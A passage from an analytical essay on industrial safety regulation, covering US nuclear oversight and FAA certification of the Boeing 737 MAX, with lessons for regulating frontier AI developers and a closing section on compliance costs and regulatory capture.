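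Hausman (2014) wrote in a summary for the London School of Economics that fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction all fell at the plants with new owners relative to the others. Her estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

The reactors also ran more. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked deregulation and consolidated ownership to a 10% increase in operating performance, mostly from shorter outages. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, confirmed the increase in output with more years of data. Because ownership was consolidated at the same time, some of the gain may have come from better managers rather than from competition.

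Hausman's explanation is that the new owners profited from safety. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. Davis and Wolfram valued the extra output at $2.5 billion a year, and Hausman puts it at more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours, which implies a price of roughly 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a reactor that produces a million kilowatt-hours an hour loses about $1.4 million in sales each day it is idle. Picker (2011) points out in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* that shareholders now bore the cost of poor operation instead of customers.

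The improvement in safety is less certain than the improvement in output. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in data and method. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side reports that safety got worse.

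This is evidence that companies selling at market prices can run hazardous plants under a binding rule without an obvious loss of safety. But the NRC regulated every reactor in the comparison, so it doesn't show what competition would have done without the rule. Hausman thinks her result depends on a regulator able to shut unsafe plants. She also warns that it may not hold for an owner about to close a plant permanently, because that owner has few future profits to protect. She could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and a plant with few minor incidents may still have a serious hidden fault.

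The new owners were not racing one another either. A reactor owner does not lose customers when a rival builds a better reactor, whereas a frontier developer that stops for six weeks may lose its lead as well as six weeks of sales. The reactor owners' incentive also works best for precautions that prevent shutdowns. When a precaution requires a shutdown, as with a special inspection, the lost sales give the owner a reason to delay it.

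### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear utilities also inspect one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other plants, who watch a plant's operators at work and compare them with the best in the industry. INPO presents its ratings to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting but does not publish them. An executive whose plant does badly has to face colleagues who could all suffer if that plant had an accident.

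Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes INPO as a surprisingly successful case of self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' dependence on one another, since an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against them all. The nuclear commentator Devanney adds that operators also have a financial reason to make their rivals careful. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on compensation for nuclear accidents, requires every operator to contribute after a large accident at any plant, so the operators in effect insure one another.

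This shared liability has a limit. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the coverage the act then required at about $660 million, far less than a major accident could cost. Hausman argues that owners' own interest in safety is not enough because they do not have to pay for all the harm from a catastrophe.

INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. The industry's own insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a poorly rated plant faces higher premiums as well as embarrassment.

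Devanney considers INPO's inspectors far better than the NRC's and stresses that no law or executive order created the institute. But he also says the operators' shared liability came from the Price-Anderson Act, so part of INPO's strength comes from legislation. INPO also benefits from the NRC's power to close plants. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered a shutdown after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the following year.

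The Peach Bottom case suggests that pressure from other companies may work only when a regulator can also threaten a shutdown. It can't settle the question, because INPO has always operated alongside the NRC. Peer review would also be harder for AI developers than it was for utilities. A utility with its own territory could let another company's engineers into its control room without losing customers, but a frontier developer would be showing its methods to direct competitors.

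### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) because it decided that the agency's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had conflicting duties. After a 1954 law allowed private companies to develop nuclear power, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes a comfortable alliance between the commission, the electric utilities and the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy.

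Two disputes helped to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the commission had to assess environmental effects itself instead of relying on the utilities' reports. Reactor licensing stopped for 18 months while the commission revised its procedures to comply. In 1972 the commission opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, which protect a reactor's core in an accident. Opponents accused it of suppressing information and intimidating its own engineers who had doubts.

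Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened the next year. A separate agency took over the promotion of nuclear power. In 1977 Congress also dissolved the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had favored the industry, and divided its work among committees with fewer industry allies.

The split did not end complaints that the regulator was too close to the companies it regulated. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, takes its title from a 1987 remark by an NRC official. He thought the agency had given in to industry pressure when it did not have to.

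### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC was concerned about cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lids of some reactors. It wanted the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. The NRC prepared an order to shut the reactor by the deadline but shelved it and let the plant run until 16 February, according to NIRS, an organisation critical of nuclear power.

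When FirstEnergy finally inspected the lid, it found cracks and a large cavity that boric acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten into the steel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the reactor's pressure. The nuclear engineer Lochbaum (2017) explains that if the lining had broken, the loss of cooling water could have caused a worse accident than Three Mile Island. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the damage the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since that accident.

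The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, concluded in December 2002 that staff had allowed a delay of about six weeks largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, ENR reported. The inspector general acknowledged the agency's goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on operators, but pointed out that the agency had asked for the inspections to protect public safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, called the report "seriously inaccurate and misleading". In his reply (NRC, 2003), he defended the draft order as prudent preparation for a situation that did not arise.

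Even if cost influenced the agency less than the inspector general thought, the pressure on it is easy to understand. A shutdown was certain to cost FirstEnergy money immediately. Letting the plant run a little longer would cost nothing if the lid held, and the chance of failure in any one week may have looked small. An agency that could hold back a finished AI model would face a similar choice, with much more money at stake.

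Other safeguards had failed before the deadline became an issue. A photograph in GAO (2004) shows the rust and boric acid on the lid that the resident inspector could see during refuelling in 2000. Lochbaum writes that managers repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart quickly. Davis-Besse also belonged to INPO, whose reviews did not prevent the damage.

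### Fukushima

Regulation failed more seriously in Japan. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power for cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa reported that the accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

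The commission found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cause a total loss of power at the plant. The regulator also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but did not order it to act. In the early 1990s, Japan's nuclear authorities had decided that operators did not need to plan for a long power failure, and then asked the operators to write the justification for that decision.

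Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, a conflict of duties that the United States had tried to end in 1974. Japan moved nuclear regulation to a separate agency in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. Competition had little to do with the failure at Fukushima. TEPCO postponed expensive protection even though no rival was undercutting it. Its household customers couldn't switch to another supplier, and its prices to them were supposed to cover its costs.

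### Did regulation price reactors out of the market?

Critics say that licensing made reactors so expensive that American utilities stopped building them. Benson's figures show that reviews took longer after the Calvert Cliffs ruling. The NRC and its predecessor took an average of 14 months to review construction permits issued before the ruling, 40 months for applications under review at the time and 33 months for later ones. For operating licences, the average rose from 21 months before the ruling to 46 months for plants under review when it came. Delays add to a plant's cost because a company that has borrowed billions to build it must pay interest while waiting to use it.

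New requirements also raised the cost of plants that already had licences. The Atomic Energy Commission applied its new standards for emergency cooling to existing reactors. *Economic and Regulatory Factors Affecting the Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plants* (Hewlett, 1996) found that Nuclear Regulatory Commission activity was the main reason operating and maintenance costs rose before their growth slowed. Some of the extra spending may not have made plants safer. Wildavsky argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each new safety device affects other parts of a plant and can create new dangers.

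The NRC's rules applied equally to all reactors, but coal and gas plants did not need an NRC licence, so stricter nuclear rules raised the cost of reactors relative to their main competitors. A rule can therefore keep every firm in an industry on equal terms and still shrink the industry, if customers can buy the same product elsewhere.

But construction also stopped for reasons other than regulation. Benson notes that in the 1980s utilities abandoned unfinished reactors because of high interest rates, lower forecasts of electricity demand and construction costs far above budget. Regulators' demands may have contributed to the overruns, but high interest rates and lower demand forecasts would have hurt any power station that took years and a large loan to build.

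Much of the delay also came from real safety questions. Benson describes a 1979 study in which Cohen examined the objections that outsiders raised at licensing hearings. The authorities rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Safety objections about preventing or containing accidents were associated with an extra 11 months of review, but procedural objections had no clear effect on its length. Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the staff's own uncertainty about reactor safety.

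The extra scrutiny may have made reactors safer. Benson found that when a reactor's operating licence took 10% longer to review, the reactor later had about 4% fewer reportable safety incidents a month. He allowed for the reactor's age and technical features, among other things, but warned that his methods could not establish cause. Companies that went through long reviews might have differed in ways he did not measure. The incidents were also minor, so his study, like Hausman's, is limited as a guide to catastrophes.

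Individual rules can be worth their cost even if the whole system is too expensive. The NRC (1997) estimated the costs and benefits of its rule on surviving a total loss of power, the kind of failure that later destroyed the reactors at Fukushima. The rule cost operators an average of slightly less than $5,000 for each person-rem of radiation exposure avoided (person-rems add up the doses of everyone exposed), and its benefits were worth about the same. A few plants that spent $5 million to $10 million pushed the average cost up.

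*Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market think tank AIER, proposes replacing federal rulebooks with private insurance and safety terms set by the market. It also proposes ending public grants and tax preferences for nuclear power. Those subsidies make the effect of regulation harder to judge, because the government raised the industry's costs while also paying some of them.

### The regulator's independence after 2025

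Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, called for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and set deadlines for its licensing decisions. *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that the order also directed the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. This partly restored the conflict of duties that Congress had tried to remove in 1974. Trump had already ordered independent agencies to send important rules to the White House for review, and in June 2025 he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he was fired without cause.

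By September 2026 the revision covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The committee supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had assessed how so many changes together would affect safety and independent oversight. It was particularly concerned about a proposal to replace the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable with fixed dose thresholds.

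FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC completed a rule in October that lets companies reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. Supporters called the older licensing routes slow and expensive. Critics feared that the change would bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data might be secret. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and that its safety standards had not changed.

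The agency has fewer experienced people to do those reviews. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most senior staff were leaving and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". The White House proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts.

In November the NRC set strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) says most complex reactor cases will follow an 18-month schedule. That is roughly half the average time construction permits took after Calvert Cliffs, though better preparation and familiar designs could justify some of the difference. The NRC dropped a proposal to limit representation by non-lawyers. The limit might have made it harder for local groups to take part.

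Two weeks later, the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Unless significant objections arrive by 17 December, the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues from February 2027. It will no longer review licence renewals routinely, and will lose its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman said the change reflected its mission.

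The NRC still makes the final decision on commercial licences. But its commissioners are now more exposed to pressure from the president, and they have less time, fewer experienced staff and less outside advice. Nobody can yet tell from the accident record whether these changes have made reactors less safe, because serious accidents are rare and most of the rules are new or unfinished.

### Conditions behind the American record

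American operators could afford strict precautions because customers paid for them or because a finished reactor earned large profits. They also had reasons besides the law to be careful, because a serious fault could close a plant for months and an accident anywhere threatened the whole industry. Inspectors could measure much of what a licence required, and the regulator could shut a plant that fell short, but even under these conditions the Davis-Besse plant came close to disaster.

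The largest AI developers have enough money for more testing, and a law could make them share liability as nuclear operators do. The other conditions would be harder to reproduce. An unsafe model can keep earning money if the people it harms aren't its customers, and developers have no agreed measure of danger comparable to a pressure limit. The regulator would also need enough political protection to stop a profitable model, and the NRC's experience since 2025 suggests that a law passed decades earlier can't guarantee that protection.

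## Aircraft certification as a precedent

Aircraft manufacturers, unlike reactor owners, lose customers when a rival builds a better product. Boeing and Airbus sell most of the world's large airliners, and both must meet common safety rules before an aircraft carries paying passengers. Their industry is therefore a closer test of premise 3, that a binding rule on every competitor removes the competitive disadvantage of safety. Amodei also wants AI regulation to be modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies Boeing's aircraft.

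### How certification works

An airliner built in the United States needs approval at three stages. A type certificate approves the design. A production certificate lets the manufacturer build copies, once the FAA is satisfied that the factory's quality controls will make each one match the design. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

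The FAA accepts that parts will fail, but it requires a failure to be rarer the more harm it would do. Its current guidance sets these limits:

| Severity | Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
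| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators derived the last figure from the record of earlier airliners, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one per 10 million hours. If a design has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, keeping to that rate means each can occur, on average, no more than once per billion hours.

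Manufacturers usually reach such low figures by duplicating parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two independent sensors both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. But the target is appropriate only if engineers have judged the severity of a fault correctly. If they assume that pilots will correct it within seconds, they may class it as major instead of catastrophic, which makes the permitted probability 10,000 times higher.

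The manufacturer must show that its design meets the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The FAA delegates many of these findings to the manufacturer's own staff, because it has few specialists and the company's engineers know the product better. These employees act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA has delegated work this way for more than 50 years, and designees often perform over 90% of certification activities. The FAA meant its current programme, which dates from 2005, to cover well-understood or low-risk designs, so its own staff could concentrate on new and critical ones.

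### The A320neo and Boeing's reply

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing at first expected to respond with an entirely new aircraft towards the end of the decade. In January 2011 the head of its airliner business told employees he did not think Boeing would put new engines on the 737.

American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, changed that plan. In the spring its chief executive told Boeing's chief executive that he was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 A320-family aircraft, half of them A320neos, but it also promised to buy 100 737s of the existing model and 100 with new engines. Boeing formally launched the version with new engines, the 737 MAX, the next month.

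This is unusually direct evidence that competition changed a company's engineering plans. An analyst quoted by the House committee estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion. Boeing could probably have afforded the difference, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares from 2013 to 2019. But however much it spent, it could not have brought a new aircraft to market in time to stop its customers from switching to Airbus. AI developers that stop to test can likewise lose customers to competitors in the meantime, even if they can afford the tests.

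### Older standards for a changed design

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and Boeing applied to amend that certificate instead of seeking a new one. Under the FAA's rule for changed products, altered parts and any areas the changes affect must normally meet the latest standards. Unaffected parts may keep the standards of the original certificate. The manufacturer can ask for an exception for an altered part if meeting the latest standard would be impractical or add little to safety.

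Boeing's application for the MAX listed 201 significant differences from the previous 737, and the FAA agreed in 2012 that the design as a whole had changed significantly. The standards the MAX had to meet still ranged from those of 1967 to those in force when Boeing applied. Boeing also chose to follow a few later ones.

The most disputed exception concerned the system that warns pilots of faults. Modern airliners have a central display that helps the crew decide which of several warnings to deal with first. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing acknowledged that the 737's existing alerts would not comply with the latest regulation, and warned that full compliance would be expensive, risk delay and require more pilot training. Boeing planned to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the safety gain, and asked its finance staff for help with "how to structure our cost story". The FAA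 accepted the argument. After the crashes, some experts told reporters that a modern system might have reduced the pilots' confusion.

Airbus needed such an exception less. The A320neo was also a modified version of an older aircraft, but the original A320 dated from the 1980s and already had a central warning display. A strict version of the rule would therefore have cost Boeing more than Airbus, although its wording was the same for both. The exception protected Boeing from a competitive disadvantage caused by the age of its design.

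The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examined how the FAA had applied the rule. The reviewers, from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA had followed the process for changed products. They found that this process worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover the cumulative effect of many changes, how systems interact or how people respond to them. They recommended assessing every change as part of the whole aircraft, with criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards.

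### The promise of no simulator training

Airlines wanted pilots to be able to fly the older 737s and the new 737 MAX interchangeably. If pilots needed only a short computer course, an airline could put the MAX into service quickly. If they needed time in a flight simulator, thousands of pilots would have to queue for a few machines. In early 2020, American Airlines had one MAX simulator for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s.

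In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised its American launch customer, Southwest Airlines, $1 million for each MAX delivered if the airline's pilots could not fly both versions interchangeably. Boeing would also reimburse some training costs if the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training. The House committee, which learned the terms from Southwest, estimated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million, assuming Southwest took every aircraft it had ordered or had an option to buy.

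In July 2014, two years before the FAA made even a provisional decision on what training to require, Boeing announced that pilots who already flew the previous 737 would not need a simulator course. In May 2015 FAA staff in Seattle wrote that computer training would probably be insufficient. They also complained that for three years Boeing had cited the effect on pilot training as a reason for not meeting the latest design standards.

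The two goals reinforced each other, because keeping older standards made the new aircraft resemble the old one, and that resemblance supported the case for giving pilots little training. The FAA could have required simulator training for every MAX pilot, but Boeing had a strong incentive to shape its design and evidence to avoid that requirement.

### MCAS

The new engines were too large to fit where the old ones had hung, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could cause a stall (a loss of lift). In one test manoeuvre, the pilot's controls also did not resist as smoothly as the rules required. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the purpose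 of MCAS as keeping the aircraft's handling consistent with earlier 737s.

MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. If the reading wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilot had corrected it. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that Boeing never told the FAA about this test.

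Boeing also had a reason for presenting MCAS as an extension of an existing system. According to a summary of a 2013 meeting, if the company emphasised that MCAS was a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a redesign that gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The FAA staff who decided on training did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

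Delegation made such gaps harder to notice. The FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing engineers, including one who represented the FAA, had raised concerns about the single sensor or repeated activation. No rule required them to pass these concerns to the agency, and they did not. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the FAA's representatives at the company said they had experienced undue pressure.

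The international reviewers also concluded that the FAA was too little involved and knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reports that they found too few FAA specialists on the project.

A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The same aircraft had survived the fault a day earlier because a third pilot in the cockpit recognised what to switch off. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar fault, killing 157 people. The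 FAA grounded the MAX three days later and kept it grounded until November 2020. FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues that Boeing had to resolve.

### What the common rules left open

Boeing won these advantages mostly within the rules. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found no breach of the agency's regulations in the certification of MCAS. Boeing could not undercut Airbus by ignoring the handling standard, and it added MCAS partly to meet that standard. Premise 3 therefore holds to the extent that neither manufacturer could sell an aircraft that openly failed a requirement.

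But the common rules only moved competitive pressure to the matters they left open: which older standards a modified design could keep, how much training pilots needed, and how the manufacturer's own staff judged the risk. Boeing could save time or attract customers on each of these without breaking an explicit requirement. The mistakes reinforced one another, because less training left pilots less prepared for a fault that the company had underestimated.

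Competition was probably not the only cause. Current and former employees told the House committee that Boeing's culture had shifted from engineering towards finance after its merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. A monopoly with the same managers might also have cut costs. The case also doesn't show how Boeing would have behaved without certification, and it might have taken larger risks.

A large penalty does little to deter a firm that misjudges the danger, as Boeing seems to have done. By January 2020 the crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion, more than 45 times the sum it might have owed Southwest. If that contract were the only consideration, avoiding simulator training would have been profitable only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about two percentage points. Boeing also stood to lose sales if the training were required, which would have justified a somewhat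 larger risk, but its managers seem to have thought there was hardly any risk at all. The programme's chief engineer told investigators that he was confident of avoiding a simulator requirement.

A release gate for AI could leave similar questions open. If a modified model needs fewer tests than a new one, a developer has a reason to describe its next model as a modification. If the required safeguards depend on how dangerous the developer judges the model to be, the employees who make that judgement will face commercial pressure. Stricter tests would help only if the rule also controlled who could avoid them.

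### The fall in accident rates

The MAX is an exception to a very good record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of dying in an accident or attack fell about 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents among 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one per 5.8 million flights.

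Some years can still be bad. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, and in June an Air India crash killed 260, including people on the ground. Fatal accidents are now so rare that one or two large ones can change a year's figures. The long-term trend is therefore better evidence of how safe flying has become.

The joint review credited FAA certification with a "major role" in producing airliners with an exemplary safety record. This is plausible, because certification made duplicated systems and failure testing standard for every manufacturer. But pilots also gained better simulators, instruments that warn of the ground or other aircraft, and training in working as a crew. Air traffic control, maintenance and weather forecasts improved too. Regulators required some of these improvements through separate rules for airlines and pilots.

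Differences between countries help to separate the effect of certification from other causes of airline safety. Barnett and Reig Torra found that passengers in the most dangerous group of countries ran more than 30 times the risk of those in the safest group. Airlines in both groups fly mostly Boeing and Airbus aircraft with certified designs, so the gap must come largely from the age of the aircraft, how airlines maintain and fly them, and how well governments supervise the airlines. Certification may be necessary for today's level of safety, but it can't explain all of it.

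### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines also compete under common safety rules, but their finances still seem to affect their safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and incidents, particularly among smaller carriers. Rules may set a minimum for inspections or training hours, but an airline chooses whether to do more, and one short of money may not. This finding is a correlation, however, and bad management could cause both losses and accidents.

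Later research suggests a less simple relationship. According to Brigham Young University, where Peter Madsen works, his study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's performance and its profit goal was associated with a 7% fall in the likelihood of an accident. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its goal, perhaps because a small saving could then decide whether it met that goal.

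Rose looked at how profitable airlines were, while Madsen looked at how far each was from its own target. Both found that airlines under the same rules are not equally safe. If Madsen is right, an AI regulator should worry about a developer that is about to meet a launch date or overtake a rival, as well as one that is running out of money.

Before 1978 the US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes, which sheltered airlines from price competition. Rose describes the fear that US airlines' good safety record had depended on this shelter, much as some high-reliability organisations may have depended on theirs. The accident rate continued to fall after deregulation, so the shelter was not essential. But the FAA's safety rules remained in force throughout, and new technology was also making flying safer.

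Airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than a rival. The economist Savage argues that in theory airlines should offer different levels of safety to different passengers, but market failures lead mainstream airlines to offer much the same level, as in the earlier example of hidden quality.

### The 2020 reform and the door plug

In December 2020, Congress tried to close several of the gaps with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and bans the companies from interfering with their work. It also makes manufacturers disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must check the assumptions behind a new critical system, such as how fast a pilot will respond, before it delegates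 findings about that system to the manufacturer.

The law also restricted the use of older standards by barring the FAA, after two years, from certifying an airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew. The deadline would have applied to the MAX 7 and MAX 10, two versions of the aircraft that the FAA had not finished certifying. At Boeing's request, Congress exempted both in December 2022, on condition that the company add other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet. The exchange may have been reasonable, since pilots can benefit from similar cockpits across a fleet, but it kept an exception for an old design that the law was meant to end.

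The next serious failure showed that a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, protects passengers only if each aircraft is built to that design. On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair damaged rivets, but the company had no record of its removal. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and oversee its staff adequately, and also criticised the FAA's supervision of the company.

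After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new MAX aircraft a month. This addressed commercial pressure more directly than a fine, because the company could no longer gain by building faster. In October 2025, the agency raised the limit to 42. Before the crashes, Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. At that rate, four more aircraft would be worth $48 million to $60 million a month.

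In late September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA had withdrawn this delegated authority for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The change freed inspectors to spend more time watching production, but it also restored a responsibility that Boeing had lost over its safety record.

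The danger of that arrangement was already known. Earlier in September the FAA had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, the FAA said, a Boeing employee had pressed an FAA representative to approve a MAX that the representative thought did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The 2020 law had banned this kind of pressure. The proposed fines equalled about a quarter of the profit on one aircraft, based on Moody's old estimate.

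### What made certification workable

Aircraft certification depends first on failures that engineers can measure. Test flights alone can't establish that a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight hour. To be 95% confident of that, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without the failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft 1,000 years if each flew 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how those failures might combine. Nobody can yet divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates. A popular model may handle enough requests to reveal rare faults quickly, but only after its release.

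Ordinary aircraft software has a similar problem, because it does not wear out like a pump. Regulators therefore ask for more rigorous development and testing when an error could do more harm. This approach would be a more realistic precedent for AI than a numerical limit, but it only works if engineers can specify what the software should do and trace each requirement to a test. The method can fail even for simple software. MCAS responded to its sensor much as its designers intended, but they had misjudged what would happen when the reading was wrong.

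Aircraft also stay in production long enough to justify slow approval. The FAA took about five years to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, a version of an aircraft already on sale for half a century. A manufacturer can spread the cost of certification over thousands of sales, and what regulators learn about a design remains useful for decades. Frontier AI developers replace their models within months, so even a one-year review could outlast a model's commercial life.

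Finally, the aviation industry learns from public investigations of its accidents. Crashes are hard to hide, flight recorders preserve evidence, and independent investigators publish detailed findings that every manufacturer and airline can use. The Indonesian authorities published a full report on the Lion Air crash, and the House committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others. Harm from AI is harder to trace, and California keeps developers' incident reports confidential. An AI regulator would need the power to investigate incidents and publish findings that other developers could use.

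## Unequal compliance costs and regulatory capture

Complying with the same safety rule can take a much larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose that tests, audits and legal advice cost each developer $50 million a year. That would be about 0.08% of revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue, the annual rate Anthropic had reached by August 2026, and 10% for a company with $500 million.

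A compulsory delay can be just as unequal. During a six-week wait, a large developer keeps selling its existing models. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell would spend about $28 million of its investors' money.

### Raising rivals' costs

A large firm may welcome a rule that costs it money. Steven Salop and David Scheffman argue in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can gain from a burden on its whole industry if the burden raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's own costs.

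Suppose small firms can supply a service for $20 a month per customer, a large firm can supply it for $15, and competition among the small firms keeps the price at $20. A rule then adds $4 to the small firms' costs and $1 to the large firm's. The small firms have to charge $24. The large firm can charge the same, so it earns $8 per customer instead of $5. Its total profit rises as long as the higher price drives away fewer than three-eighths of its customers.

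Most of the harm from a fixed yearly cost comes from driving small firms out of business. If the $50 million forced the smaller developer to close and a fifth of its sales went to the larger one, the larger one would gain $100 million in revenue. If half of that was profit, it would cover the larger developer's own $50 million compliance cost.

Both examples assume that the small firms are serious competitors. A frontier developer's most serious competitors are other very large companies, which can pay $50 million as easily as it can, so Anthropic could not use such a rule to hold back OpenAI or Google.

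### Evidence from data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since 25 May 2018, is an example of a binding rule that covers both large and small firms. It limits how companies may collect and share personal data, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

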